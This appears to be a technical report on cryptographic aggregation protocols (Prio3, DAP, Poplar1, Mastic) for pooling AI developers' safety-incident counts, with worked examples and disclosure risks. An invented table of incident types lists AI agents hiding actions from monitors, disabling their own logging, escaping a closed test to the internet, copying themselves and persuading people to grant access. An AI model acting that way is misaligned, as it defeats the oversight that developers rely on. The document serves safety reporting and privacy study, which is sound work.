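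A cleverer forger could choose an *h* that agrees with *f* × *g* at a few points and hope that the servers pick one of them. The servers test whether *t*(*f*(*t*)*g*(*t*) − *h*(*t*)) is zero at *t* = *r*. With *M* multiplications, *f* and *g* have degree at most *M*, so this expression has degree at most 2*M* + 1 and, unless it is zero everywhere, is zero at no more than 2*M* + 1 points. If *r* can take |F| values, the forger goes undetected with probability at most (2*M* + 1)/|F|. A longer circuit doesn't help the forger avoid this test, because both inputs are still correct at the first multiplication where the developer lies, so the forged *h* differs from *f* × *g* there.

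The bound is 3/101, or about 3 per cent, for the yes-or-no answer modulo 101, and 9/101 for the four-digit count. Both are far too high for real use. With a field of about 2^128 values, the size Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest, the bound for the count drops to about 3 in 10^38.

Step 4 still requires the servers to multiply two hidden numbers, *u* = *f*(*r*) and *v* = *r* × *g*(*r*). Prio uses a method that the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991. The developer also sends shares of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c*. The servers reveal to each other *d* = *u* − *a* and *e* = *v* − *b*, which look random because *a* and *b* are. The product they want is

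*uv* = *de* + *db* + *ea* + *c*.

Every term on the right is a public number, a hidden number already split into shares, or a public number times a hidden one, so each server can calculate its share of *uv* by itself.

The developer being tested also supplies *c*, a value used in the test. If *c* is wrong by some amount, the result of the test shifts by that amount at every point. The extra factor *t* in the test stops a dishonest developer whose *h* is wrong by a constant from choosing *c* to cancel the error exactly. Because of this factor, the expression still isn't zero everywhere, and the same bound applies.

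The check works only if the developer does not know *r* when it prepares the proof and both servers follow the rules. The proof also doesn't show that the submitted number is accurate, so F could submit 3 instead of 9 and pass. Whether anyone can check the inputs is a separate question.

Choosing the upper limit involves a compromise. A limit of 12 would have stopped company D when it counted its near misses by mistake and submitted 13. But a company that really had 40 incidents couldn't report them, and its rejection or absence would reveal to the servers that it had had a bad quarter. A limit of 1,000 would let that company report, but would also let a single company add as many as 1,000 false incidents to the total.

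### What Prio3 changed

Prio3 is the version that a pool would use today. It keeps the secret sharing and the random-point test but makes the proofs shorter and more flexible. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies Prio3. The paper is a draft for the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the body that sets internet standards. A verifiable distributed aggregation function (VDAF) is any protocol that adds up hidden numbers and checks their validity.

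The biggest simplification is that developers no longer supply *a*, *b* and *c*. Instead, the servers reveal *f*(*r*) and *g*(*r*) to each other and multiply them directly. This is safe because the random starting values hide the answers. In the example, the servers would see that *f*(3) = 44, which fits a yes with a starting value of 30 and a no with a starting value of 79 equally well. The servers must not use a test point at which the lines carry real values, such as *r* = 1, where *f* is the answer itself.

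Prio3 can also use a larger piece of the circuit in place of a single multiplication, and it can merge many checks into one. To test whether every number in a hidden list is 0 or 1, the servers multiply the result of each check by a different power of a random number and add up the products. The sum is zero if every entry is valid and almost certainly nonzero otherwise.

Merging the checks allows a new attack, because Prio3 derives that random number from the submission. A cheating developer can try one set of shares after another on its own computers until it finds one that lets a false submission pass. Barnes and colleagues therefore require either a field of about 2^128 values or at least three proofs in a field of about 2^64. Simple counts and sums don't merge checks, so one proof in the smaller field is enough for them.

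Since January 2026, Prio3 has also handled any upper limit efficiently by adjusting the last weight. For a limit of 12, the four digits have weights 1, 2, 4 and 5. These add up to 12, so nobody can encode a larger number. F would encode its 9 as 4 + 5.

If operators set different limits in F's software and on the servers, the check can miss the mistake. For example, if F's software used a limit of 12 and the servers used 15, the digits would pass the check, but the servers would give the last digit a weight of 8 and read F's 9 as 12. Barnes and colleagues warn that Prio3 does not tie a report to such settings, so the surrounding protocol must ensure that everyone uses the same ones.

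The 2023 paper *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, which has the same title as the draft, proved that Prio3 meets its security goals after minor changes to the draft. Later drafts include changes based on that analysis.

### Encodings for other statistics

Although the servers can only add, the collector can still compute many other statistics. Each developer first encodes its figure as a list of numbers, and the collector works out the statistic from the sums. The encodings below come from the 2017 paper; the safety figures are examples of how a pool might use them.

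| Statistic | What each report contains | How the collector gets the answer | A safety figure it would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The number and its binary digits | Reads off the total | Control incidents in a quarter |
| Mean | The same as for a sum | Divides the total by the number of reports | Average days from an incident to its discovery, with one report per incident |
| Variance | The number and its square | Subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares | How much developers differ on a shared evaluation |
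| Histogram | A list with 1 in one position and 0 in all others | Reads off the number in each position | How many developers fall into each range of failure rates |
| Logical OR | All zeros for no, a random string of bits for yes | Any result other than all zeros means at least one yes | Whether any developer has seen a model try to copy its own weights |
| Maximum | A yes for every position up to the number, a no for the rest | Finds the highest position with at least one yes | The most days that any escape went unnoticed |

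The variance also reveals the mean, because the collector needs both sums. With so few developers, the two figures together may expose individual companies' rates. In the earlier example, five companies have failure rates of 1 per cent and the sixth has a rate of 31 per cent. The rates add up to 36 and their squares to 966, so the mean is 6 and the variance is 966/6 − 36 = 125, a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The sixth company can subtract its own 31 and 961 to find that the other five rates add up to 5, and so do their squares. Each of those rates must therefore be exactly 1 per cent. From the mean alone, the sixth company could not have ruled out one company at 5 per cent and four at zero.

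For a histogram, the validity proof shows that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries add up to 1, so no developer can be counted twice. The ranges have to be fixed in advance. Histograms are also the practical way to get a median. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh prove that no compact encoding gives an exact median for large numbers of contributors, but this isn't a problem with six developers and a few dozen ranges.

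The OR encoding uses addition without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0 in each position. Two random strings cancel completely only if they are identical, which has a 1 in 2^128 chance for 128-bit strings. The result hides how many developers answered yes, which might make it easier for the first company with a worrying incident to take part. The encoding needs no validity proof, since every string counts as either a yes or a no.

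Computing the maximum means applying OR separately to each position. For a number with a large range, developers can use positions that cover 1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on, which gives an answer correct to within a factor of two.

The current draft defines five variants of Prio3: a count of yes answers, a sum, a list of sums, a histogram, and a list of yes-or-no answers with a limit on the number of yeses. OR and maximum are not included, so a pool that used the standard software would have to get its maximum from a histogram, which reveals more than the maximum alone.

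The last variant would suit a checklist of twenty known behaviours and would show how many developers have seen each one. If the behaviours can't be listed in advance, the pool needs distributed point functions instead. The list of sums could carry incidents and agent-hours in a single report, but it applies the same upper limit to both, so developers would have to state their hours in large units or submit them separately.

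### What the guarantee covers

The privacy guarantee in Barnes and colleagues' version holds even if an attacker controls the collector, some of the contributors and all but one of the servers. The attacker learns nothing about an honest contributor's figure beyond what it can deduce from the total.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh define what it means for an attacker to learn nothing beyond the total. Their definition uses a hypothetical computer program that knows the public settings and the total of the honest contributors' figures, but none of the individual figures. The protocol is private if, for every attacker the definition covers, such a program could produce a fake record of the whole exchange that the attacker could not tell from the real one. The attacker then learns nothing from the real record except the total, because the program could have produced an equivalent record without the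 individual figures.

Suppose company A in the example secretly works with server 1. Together they see A's count of 4, the left-hand column of shares and, once it is published, the total of 23. They can subtract 4 from 23 and learn that the other five companies had 19 incidents. The guarantee allows this because 19 is the total of the honest contributors' figures. It also means they can't learn anything about how those 19 incidents divide among B, C, D, E and F.

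If five of the six developers worked together, the total of the honest contributors would be the sixth company's own count. The guarantee would still hold, but it would not protect that count. The 2017 paper therefore makes the honest server responsible for ensuring, by means outside the protocol, that enough honest contributors have taken part. How much a total reveals when only a few developers contribute is a separate question from whether the cryptography works.

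In August 2026, Stanislav Smyshlyaev, who steered the VDAF draft through its final review, raised an extreme version of this problem in the record of IRTF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026). The draft allows one organisation to play several roles. If the two servers are also the only two contributors, either can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's, even if the other server is honest. Smyshlyaev asked for the draft to address this case or drop the claim that one honest server is always enough. The next draft still allows combined roles and still promises privacy if one server is honest. That promise is defensible on a strict reading, since the attacker deduces the figure from the total. But two rival developers planning to run the servers themselves should take the warning seriously.

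The guarantee of a correct total is much weaker than the guarantee of privacy. A single dishonest server cannot read any developer's numbers, but it can change the total without anyone noticing.

### What it costs to run

Prio's main advantage in 2017 was its speed. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh ran it on five servers in data centres in the United States, Ireland and Germany. They found it 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a comparable system with conventional validity proofs was 267 times slower than the unprotected one. For a survey with 434 true-or-false questions, a contributor's computer took 26 milliseconds to prepare a submission, and the servers took less than 2 milliseconds on average to process it.

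Those figures mattered to designers who expected millions of phones. If six developers each answered 434 questions once a quarter, the 2017 servers would have needed about 12 milliseconds to process each round, or about half a second with the conventional proofs. An AI safety pool would spend its money on secure hosting, staff, audits and lawyers. It could use a larger field and extra proofs, and should probably choose software that outsiders can easily inspect over software that runs fast.

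### Who does what under DAP

Prio3 specifies the calculations but not how the parties exchange messages. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol for that exchange, known as DAP, with four roles. The client is the contributor, here a developer. The leader and the helper are the two servers, and the leader does most of the organising. The collector requests and receives the total.

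One quarter's count would go through these stages:

1. **Setting up.** The parties agree on the statistic, its upper limit, the reporting period and the minimum number of reports in a total. The servers also agree on a secret key that determines the random test points. They must fix it before any reports arrive, because a dishonest server could otherwise choose a key that makes the check leak information, and they must keep it from the developers, who could use it to forge proofs.
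2. **Uploading.** Each developer splits its count, encrypts one share so that only the leader can read it and the other so that only the helper can, and sends both to the leader. It encrypts them together with the task's settings, which should stop a developer with the wrong upper limit from contributing a misread number.
3. **Checking.** The leader passes the helper's encrypted share on. The two servers check the validity proof together and drop the report if it fails.
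4. **Adding.** Each server adds its share of every accepted report to a running sum.
5. **Collecting.** The collector asks the leader for the total. The leader obtains the helper's sum, and the collector receives both sums in a form that only it can decrypt. It adds them up. Neither server learns the total unless the collector shares it.

Both shares pass through the leader, where only ordinary encryption protects the helper's share. This protection is weaker than the secrecy provided by splitting a count into shares. A leader that kept copies of both shares and later obtained the helper's decryption key could read every developer's count, so the helper should guard its key at least as carefully as the shares.

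DAP also gives each report a random identifier so that the servers can reject any report they have already counted. Once the collector has received a total, the servers accept no more reports for that period, because comparing the old total with a new one would reveal what the late reports added.

Under that rule, a developer using DAP could not add an incident discovered late, like the one from January that Anthropic found in August, to a total the pool had already collected. The pool would have to count incidents by date of discovery or wait many months before collecting each total.

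Geoghegan and colleagues designed DAP for tasks with far more contributors than a pool of six companies would have. They write that reasonable privacy requires "a large number of Clients", although the protocol does not prevent a task with only six.

### Where the two drafts stand

Neither specification is final. As of mid-November, the latest VDAF draft was version 22, dated 14 August 2026. The responsible research group finished its last call for comments in July without major objections. The IRTF's steering group opened its vote on 18 October, and the first three members to vote had recorded no objection by the end of that month. Public implementations include the Rust library libprio-rs and part of Cloudflare's CIRCL library.

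DAP is further behind. Its working group had planned to submit a finished text in December 2023, but the latest version is still a draft, number 20, from October 2026. The group held its last call in September 2025. According to the history of an earlier version, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Pitman, Patton and colleagues, 2026), the draft was delayed after that because, in December 2025, it needed changes in response to reviewers and depended on the VDAF draft, which had not yet reached its own last call. The VDAF draft has now passed that stage, so DAP may move faster in 2027.

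Unfinished standards are a serious obstacle for browser and phone makers, whose products have to work with servers run by many other organisations. But six developers and two server operators could agree to run the same version of the same software and to change it together.

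## Distributed point functions: finding incident types that several developers have seen

A developer that finds an unfamiliar attack in its logs would like to know whether other developers have seen it, but may not want to reveal an attack that nobody else has seen. The pool therefore needs to find every string submitted by at least a threshold number of developers, T, and reveal as little as possible about the other strings. A string here is any sequence of binary digits, such as a code for a type of incident or a network address that an attacker used.

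A histogram is a poor way to find incident types that several developers have seen, because the collector would see every count, including counts of one, and a list with a position for every possible string soon becomes too long to send. A 40-bit code has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so at Prio3's 16 bytes per position each developer would upload about 18 terabytes.

In *Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters*, Boneh, Boyle and colleagues (2020) solved the problem for companies that collect data from millions of devices. In one of their examples, a browser maker wants to know which web addresses crash its browser for more than 1,000 users, without learning who visited them. Their system, Poplar, is the basis of Poplar1, which Barnes and colleagues specify alongside Prio3.

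### A function split into two keys

A point function is zero for every input except one. If a developer's string is 10, its function gives 1 for the input 10 and 0 for 00, 01 and 11. Adding the six developers' functions gives the number of developers that submitted each string.

A distributed point function splits such a function into two keys, *k*₁ and *k*₂, one for each server. Either server can evaluate its own key at any input *x* and get a share of the answer:

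Eval(*k*₁, *x*) + Eval(*k*₂, *x*) = 1 if *x* is the secret string, and 0 otherwise.

Neither key alone reveals the secret string. To count the developers that submitted a particular string, each server evaluates its six keys at that string and adds up the results. The collector then adds the two sums.

Prio is easy to confuse with this technique because both use two servers and the same draft covers both. Prio's core needs only additive shares and validity proofs. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh treat distributed point functions as an optional way to compress the shares of a long list that is mostly zeros.

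### Building the keys

The keys have to be much shorter than the list they replace. They let each server regenerate any part of the list when it needs it.

The possible strings form a tree. Each left branch adds a 0 to the string and each right branch adds a 1, so going right and then left from the root gives the string 10. Each server holds a seed (a random number) and a control bit at the root. A public generator expands any seed into a new seed and a new control bit for each branch, and always gives the same result for the same seed.

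The developer constructs the keys so that the servers have different seeds and opposite control bits at every node on the path to the secret string. At any node off the path, they have the same seed and the same bit, so everything they compute below that node is identical and cancels when one server's result is subtracted from the other's.

To enforce the rule, the developer gives both servers the same correction word for each level. A server applies the word only if its control bit is 1. Exactly one server applies it at nodes on the path, while either both or neither apply it at other nodes, so the servers' values there stay identical.

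Here is a small example for the secret string 10, with invented generator outputs and seeds modulo 101.

1. At the root, server 1 has seed 17 and bit 0, and server 2 has seed 58 and bit 1. The generator turns 17 into seed 40 and bit 1 on the left, and 22 and 0 on the right. It turns 58 into 71 and 0 on the left, and 93 and 0 on the right.
2. The path goes right, so the left-hand values must match. The first correction word is "add 70 to both seeds and flip both bits", and only server 2 applies it. Its left seed becomes 141, or 40 modulo 101, and its left bit becomes 1, both the same as server 1's. On the right it now has 62 and 1, while server 1 has 22 and 0.
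3. The path then goes left, so the right-hand values must match. The generator turns 22 into 5 and 1 on the left, and 88 and 1 on the right. It turns 62 into 34 and 0 on the left, and 13 and 1 on the right. The second correction word is "add 75 to both seeds and flip neither bit". Server 2 applies it and gets 8 on the left and 88 on the right.
4. In the other half of the tree, both servers have seed 40 and bit 1. The generator turns 40 into 12 and 0 on the left, and 29 and 1 on the right. Both servers add 75, which gives them 87 at 00 and 3 at 01.
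5. Each server treats its final seed as a number, and server 2 puts a minus sign in front of its own. At 10 this gives 5 − 8 = −3, but the answer should be 1. The developer therefore supplies a last correction of 4, which a server adds before any minus sign if its bit is 1. At 10 only server 1 adds it, and 9 − 8 = 1.

| Input | Server 1's share | Server 2's share | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
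| 00 | 87 | 14 | 0 |
| 01 | 7 | 94 | 0 |
| **10** | **9** | **93** | **1** |
| 11 | 92 | 9 | 0 |

The correction words don't reveal the path. Server 1 knows its own two seeds, 40 and 22, and the correction, 70, but neither of server 2's seeds. The correction fits a path to the right if server 2's left seed was 71, and a path to the left if server 2's right seed was 53.

Real systems use seeds of about 128 bits, combine them bit by bit instead of modulo 101, and run the generator again to get the final numbers. Secrecy depends on the generator being unpredictable. A server with unlimited computing power could try every possible seed for the other server, but that search would not work against a plain additive share.

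Poplar's search has to count prefixes as well as whole strings, so it needs an incremental distributed point function, which gives 1 at every node along the path to a developer's string. A developer with the string 10 therefore also counts towards the prefix 1. For a 256-bit string, Boneh and colleagues report a key of 6.2 kilobytes, compared with 543 kilobytes for a separate set of keys at each level.

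### Searching the tree one digit at a time

In Poplar1 the collector first asks how many strings begin with 0 and how many with 1. It keeps each prefix that has at least T reports, extends it once with a 0 and once with a 1, and asks again. It drops any prefix with fewer than T reports, because no string that begins with that prefix can have T reports.

Take six developers, T = 3 and an invented list of eight incident types:

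| Code | What the agent did | Developers reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | Deleted data without being asked | None |
| 001 | Contacted outsiders without permission | B |
| 010 | Hid an action from its monitor | D |
| 011 | Switched off its own logging | E |
| 100 | Used a password it had found | None |
| 101 | Reached the internet from a closed test | A, C, F |
| 110 | Copied itself to another computer | None |
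| 111 | Persuaded a person to give it access | None |

The search takes three rounds:

| Round | Counts | Prefixes kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0: 3, 1: 3 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 00: 1, 01: 2, 10: 3, 11: 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 100: 0, 101: 3 | 101 |

The pool announces that at least three developers have seen an agent reach the internet from a closed test. B, D and E now know to check their own logs for it.

With six reports and a threshold of three, at most two prefixes can meet the threshold in each round. A search through 256-bit strings therefore needs at most 1,022 counts, although there are about 10^77 possible strings. Boneh and colleagues ran such a search with 400,000 contributors in 54 minutes, so computing time would not be a constraint with six contributors.

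A dishonest developer could try to build keys that give 1 at several strings and so vote for all of them. In each round the servers check that a developer's values *v*₁, *v*₂, … contain at most one 1 and are otherwise zero. They choose random numbers *r*₁, *r*₂, … and test, on shares, whether

(*r*₁*v*₁ + *r*₂*v*₂ + …)² = *r*₁²*v*₁ + *r*₂²*v*₂ + …

If the only 1 is in the second position, both sides equal *r*₂². If there are 1s in the first two positions, the left side has an extra 2*r*₁*r*₂, which is almost never zero. A dishonest server could check a guess about where the 1 is by shifting its share to match the guess and seeing whether the report still passes. To prevent that, the developer also sends a copy of its values multiplied by a secret random number, so that any such shift makes the test result random.

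The check applies to one report at a time. If developers send a separate report for each incident type they have seen, the servers can limit how many reports each developer sends but cannot detect whether two of them contain the same string. One company could submit the string 101 three times and reach the threshold alone. The pool would have to rely on each developer to remove its own duplicates. Every developer should also send the same number of reports, filling any gaps with an agreed "nothing to report" code, because otherwise the number of reports would reveal to the servers how many types each company had seen.

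The members also have to choose T before they start. Barnes and colleagues forbid the servers from using a report twice at the same level of the tree, since that could expose the string. If T = 3 finds nothing and the members want to try T = 2, they have to submit new reports.

### When the strings have to match exactly

The search finds a shared incident only if every developer encodes it with the same digits. If C had classified its escape as the use of a found password and submitted 100, the count for 101 would have been 2 and the pool would have announced nothing. Boneh and colleagues suggest searching for clusters of similar strings as a future extension, but Poplar1 does not support this.

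The developers therefore need an agreed list of incident types, and with one, they may not need distributed point functions. In Prio3, a list of 10,000 types takes up about 160 kilobytes, at 16 bytes per entry, which six companies could easily send. Poplar1's remaining advantage would be that it hides most of the types that only one or two developers have seen, whereas Prio3 reveals every count to the collector.

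The technique is more useful for strings that companies can produce identically without agreeing on a list, such as an attacker's network address, the name of a malicious software package or the digital fingerprint of a file. Jailbreaks are harder to match because changing one character produces a different string.

The servers can also count particular strings without searching. Boneh and colleagues describe a browser maker that checks how many users have a suspect website as their homepage, without showing users the list of suspect sites. A government agency might similarly ask how many developers had seen each of fifty attack addresses, without publishing them. The servers would have to know the list, and the developers would have to accept that the agency could tell when only one developer had seen an address.

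### What Mastic adds

In Poplar1, each report adds 1 to the count for its string. *Mastic* (Mouris, Patton and colleagues, 2025) lets each string carry a weight, such as the number of incidents of that type. The pooled results could then show how many times the shared type of incident had happened and how many developers had seen it.

The threshold should apply to the number of developers, because a company with nine incidents could pass a threshold of nine incidents by itself. Mastic allows a weight to be a list of numbers, so F could submit 101 with the weight (1, 9), meaning one developer and nine incidents. If A submitted 101 with (1, 4) and C submitted it with (1, 7), the total would be (3, 20). The search would use the first number to decide which prefixes to keep, and the collector would read the number of incidents from the second.

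The servers make three checks. They verify a validity proof, of the kind Prio3 uses, to confirm that the weight is allowed. They compare short fingerprints to confirm that a developer's weight appears under only one prefix at each level. They also check that the weight at each node equals the sum of the weights at the two nodes below it, so a developer cannot enter 9 incidents near the root and 900 further down.

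Mastic can also break down an ordinary total by category without revealing which category each report belongs to. For example, incident counts could be split by the kind of work the agent was doing, although with six developers some categories would contain reports from only one company.

Mouris and colleagues report that Mastic is more than ten times faster than Poplar for an ordinary search, partly because its checks take one round of messages per level instead of two. On the connection Boneh and colleagues used, between opposite coasts of the United States, Poplar's two rounds per level would mean about half a minute of waiting for a 256-bit string. That delay matters little for a quarterly pool, so the weights are a better reason to choose Mastic than its speed.

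The IETF's proposed specification, *Mastic* (2025), describes the protocol as a drop-in replacement for Poplar1, but the IETF's record for *The Mastic VDAF* (Davis, Mouris and colleagues, 2024) lists the latest revision as expired. The open-source library *prio 0.17.0* has working code for both protocols, so a pool could try Mastic without waiting for a standard.

### What the search gives away

Besides the answer, the collector in the example learns that three developers' codes begin with 0, one of them with 00 and two with 01. From the list of types it can conclude that exactly one company had an agent that either deleted data or contacted outsiders. The search was supposed to hide incidents that only one developer had seen, although the collector doesn't learn that the company was B. Mastic leaks prefixes in the same way, and Barnes and colleagues describe the leak as inherent to any search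 that uses these keys.

Developers could reduce it by hashing their strings first. A hash function turns any string into a random-looking one of fixed length, so similar incidents no longer share a prefix. The hashes of three unrelated strings would share their first five bits only about once in 1,000 times. Hashing works well for file fingerprints or long attack texts, but it helps much less with a list of eight incident types, because anyone can hash all eight and compare the results.

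If the string were hashed, B, D and E also could not read the result, since only the companies that submitted the string would recognise its hash. Boneh and colleagues describe an extension that stores the full text beneath the hash, so the servers can recover it once enough developers have submitted it. Poplar1 reports have no room for the text, so B, D and E would have to ask for it through another channel.

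A dishonest server can learn much more by steering the search towards a rare string. In the original Poplar both servers see the counts, and they ask only about the prefix ending in 0, getting the other count by subtraction. Suppose server 1 wants to know what the single report under 00 contains:

- In round 2 the true count for 00 is 1. Server 1 adds 2 to its share, so the count appears to be 3. The count for 01 then appears to be 3 − 3 = 0. Nothing looks wrong to server 2, and the search continues below 00.
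- In round 3 the true count for 000 is 0. Server 1 adds 1, so the two counts appear to be 1 for 000 and 2 for 001. Neither reaches the threshold, and the pool announces only 101, which is the correct result.

From what it added, Server 1 can infer that nobody submitted 000 and that one developer therefore submitted 001. Boneh and colleagues have the honest server stop if more prefixes survive than the number of reports allows, but it would not stop here because the limit is two and only 00 and 10 survived.

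A dishonest server could then identify the company by excluding one developer's report between rounds and seeing which count falls. A few missing reports are normal in a pool of millions, but in a pool of six, the honest server should stop the search if even one report drops out.

Poplar1 sends the counts to the collector rather than to the servers, and Barnes and colleagues warn that a collector working with one server could steer the search. The collector may not need the server's help, because the draft's rules require each new prefix to extend one from the previous request but don't require that earlier prefix to have reached the threshold T. The rules also accept any list of strings as the first request. A pool should therefore have both servers check the counts and refuse to extend any prefix whose count is below the threshold. A server could still falsify the counts, as in the example,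 but the collector could no longer ignore the threshold on its own.

Poplar1 cannot use a third server, because the cancellation works only between two matching copies. Prio3 allows any number of servers. *PLASMA* (2024), an earlier system that Mastic builds on, uses three servers for this kind of search, and Mouris and colleagues explain that Mastic could do the same. With three servers, the result also stays correct if one of them is dishonest.

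### Why noise is a poor defence when T is 3

Barnes and colleagues consider differential privacy the only practical general defence against steering and recommend it for every search of this type. Each server would add random noise to its share of every count, so that nobody could tell whether a particular developer had contributed.

This works for very large groups. Boneh and colleagues give an example with 50 million contributors and a threshold of 500,000, in which the noise almost never changes a count by more than 60,000. The search therefore reliably finds every string that more than 560,000 people hold and ignores those that fewer than 440,000 hold, but it can make mistakes on strings in between.

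In a pool of six, noise that hides one developer's report has to change a count by about 1 fairly often. With T = 3, that is enough to make a type that two developers have seen look shared, or to hide a type that three have seen. Each round adds new noise, and the search loses 101 for good if the noisy count for 1, 10 or 101 falls below three. For a 256-bit string, the count has to stay at three or more through all 256 rounds.

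A trusted central party would have much the same difficulty publishing a differentially private list. Dick, Joseph and Raman (2026) study how such a party can find items that many people share when nobody knows the possible items in advance. Their method adds noise to each item's total and publishes the items whose noisy totals exceed a cutoff. They prove that it is close to the best possible when a few items are very common and most are rare. But in a pool of six companies, no item can have a count above six, so a cutoff high enough to protect a single company's item could easily exclude everything.

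## What a total gives away when only a few developers contribute

An exact total can reveal a lot even if both servers follow every rule. Barnes and colleagues point out that the sum of a single figure is that figure, however carefully the servers hid it. A sum of six figures is close to that case, because each developer already knows one of the six and may know others.

### Subtracting known figures

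In the example, the announced total is 23 incidents. F subtracts its own 9 and learns that the other five developers had 14 between them. If C and F share their counts, they can subtract their combined 16 and learn that A, B, D and E had 7. The formal privacy guarantee permits both deductions, since anyone with those figures and the total can make them.

An outsider who knows only the total can divide the 23 incidents among the six companies in 98,280 possible ways. F knows its own count, which leaves 3,060, and if C and F combine their counts, 120 remain. F can also guess which of these are likely. If it knows roughly how many agent-hours each rival ran, it can divide the other 14 incidents in proportion and estimate that C had about 5. The true figure is 7, but F had no basis for even this rough guess before the pool published the total.

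Small totals reveal more. If the total were 9, the same as F's own count, F would know that none of the others had any incidents. If it were zero, everyone would know that every developer's count was zero. Yes-or-no questions have the same problem when all the developers, or all but one, give the same answer. "Six of six have seen this behaviour" reveals all six companies' answers, and after "five of six", the company that answered no knows that the others all answered yes.

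Somebody can hold several of the figures even if no rivals conspire. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical offices, gives the example of a financial adviser who works for three of the four companies in a total and can calculate the fourth company's figure. AI developers may share outside evaluators, law firms and insurers, and under the White House accord they will also hire auditors. An auditor with A, B, C and F as clients would know about 20 of the 23 incidents and could work out that D and E had 3 between them.

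Published figures give everyone the same advantage. Suppose F discloses its 9 incidents in a share prospectus and C reports its 7 in a system card. Any reader can then subtract 16 from the total, and only the other four companies' individual counts stay hidden. If A's 4 also becomes public, readers can work out that B, D and E had 3 between them, and E, which had 2, can work out that B and D had 1 between them.

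Hundepool and colleagues give the extreme example of 100 companies, 99 of which must publish their figures because they are on the stock market. Anyone can then subtract those figures from the total to get the last company's exact figure. A statistical office can't usually tell how many of the figures outsiders already have. A pool of six developers could ask its members what they have to disclose and when. It should ask again every quarter, because new reporting laws could leave fewer members whose figures are still secret, even if the pool itself doesn't change.

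### Comparing two totals

Differencing also works on two totals that cover overlapping groups. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both the Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord. If each group published its members' total incidents for the same quarter under the same definition, subtracting the accord's total from the Forum's would cancel out those four companies and leave the combined count of Amazon and Microsoft minus that of Nvidia and SpaceX. If the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning also published a total, subtracting it from the Forum's would give the combined count of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

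A breakdown can expose a figure that the pool withholds. Suppose the 23 incidents consist of 14 in hacking evaluations, 5 in other tests, 3 in customers' use and 1 in internal use. The pool withholds the last figure because only D contributed to it, but anyone can work it out by subtracting the other three from 23. Statistical offices deal with this by withholding a second figure as well, which they call secondary suppression. If the pool did the same, it would have to leave out a figure that is harmless on its own.

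Comparing totals from different quarters can also reveal a developer's count. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe an intersection attack, in which an attacker forces one contributor offline and compares the totals before and after. The same comparison works when a developer leaves by choice. If F leaves and the other five developers have the same counts as before, the total falls from 23 to 14, and the difference of 9 is F's count.

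Real counts would vary from quarter to quarter. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the other five companies' combined count would typically differ by about 5 between one quarter and the next (√28 ≈ 5.3), so an observer's estimate for F could easily be 4 or 14. With data from four quarters before the departure and four after, the typical error in F's quarterly average would be about 2.6, assuming the other companies' rates stay steady for those two years, which is unlikely in this industry.

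The attack is more precise against cumulative figures. Suppose the pool counts developers that have *ever* seen a behaviour, and the count drops from four to three when F leaves. F must have answered yes, because none of the remaining developers can change their answer from yes to no.

### Isolating one developer

An attacker who controls the network could learn F's count without waiting for a developer to leave, by blocking the reports of A, B, C, D and E. If the servers require at least six reports, the attacker can add five false ones whose values it knows. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024) describes what a dishonest server would need to single out one person in a system designed at Apple. The target has to take part, no other honest contributor's report can be in the batch, and the attacker must supply at least *B*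 − 1 known reports, where *B* is the minimum batch size. With *B* = 6 and five false reports of zero, the servers would produce a total of 9, which is F's count.

Apple has to keep out false reports from millions of phones without learning who sent the real ones. Talwar and colleagues propose anonymous tokens that limit how many reports a phone can send, and suggest that servers could reject a batch if reports arrive at more than twice the expected rate. A pool of six developers has an easier task because its members are known. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest that servers keep a list of registered contributors' public keys and publish nothing until enough contributors have sent signed reports. The servers for this pool should wait for signed reports from all six.

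Both servers have to check the signatures, because if only the leader did, a dishonest leader could decide who was in the total and isolate any developer. Under DAP, the helper receives nothing directly from developers, so a report would need to carry proof of the sender's identity in an optional field, as Geoghegan and colleagues note. DAP doesn't require this proof because many of its intended users, such as people who use an app without logging in, have no identity to prove.

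If the pool requires all six reports, any member can block publication by withholding its own, as F might prefer to do after a terrible quarter. The members would need to agree on a penalty for missing a deadline, since the alternative is to publish a total for five, which others could compare with the previous quarter's total.

### Why a minimum batch size is not enough

DAP lets the parties set a minimum batch size, but this counts reports rather than developers. Suppose the pool sets this minimum at 100 and each developer sends one report for every 100,000 agent-hours. F's 13 million agent-hours produce 130 reports, so a batch containing only F's reports would pass.

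One report per incident would be even worse, because the leader could count F's incidents without decrypting anything.

Both problems disappear if every developer sends exactly one report per quarter, even when it has nothing to report. Geoghegan and colleagues recommend regular submissions for this reason, and also suggest that each server check that a batch contains reports from enough distinct contributors. They don't specify a minimum number of contributors, because it depends on the data, the statistic and whether the servers add noise. The check matters most in DAP's leader-selected mode, where the leader chooses each batch's reports and could choose only F's.

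Even with one signed report from each developer, F can still subtract its own 9 from the total. To prevent that, the pool would have to publish something other than the exact total.

### What differential privacy means

The best-known solution is to add random noise to the total before anyone sees it. Differential privacy specifies how much noise is enough. Chen, McMillan and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy Mechanisms for DAP*, an internet draft that expired in 2024, give the standard definition. Take any two sets of data, *D*₁ and *D*₂, that are identical except for one contribution. A method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible result *r*,

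P(*r* given *D*₁) ≤ e^ε × P(*r* given *D*₂).

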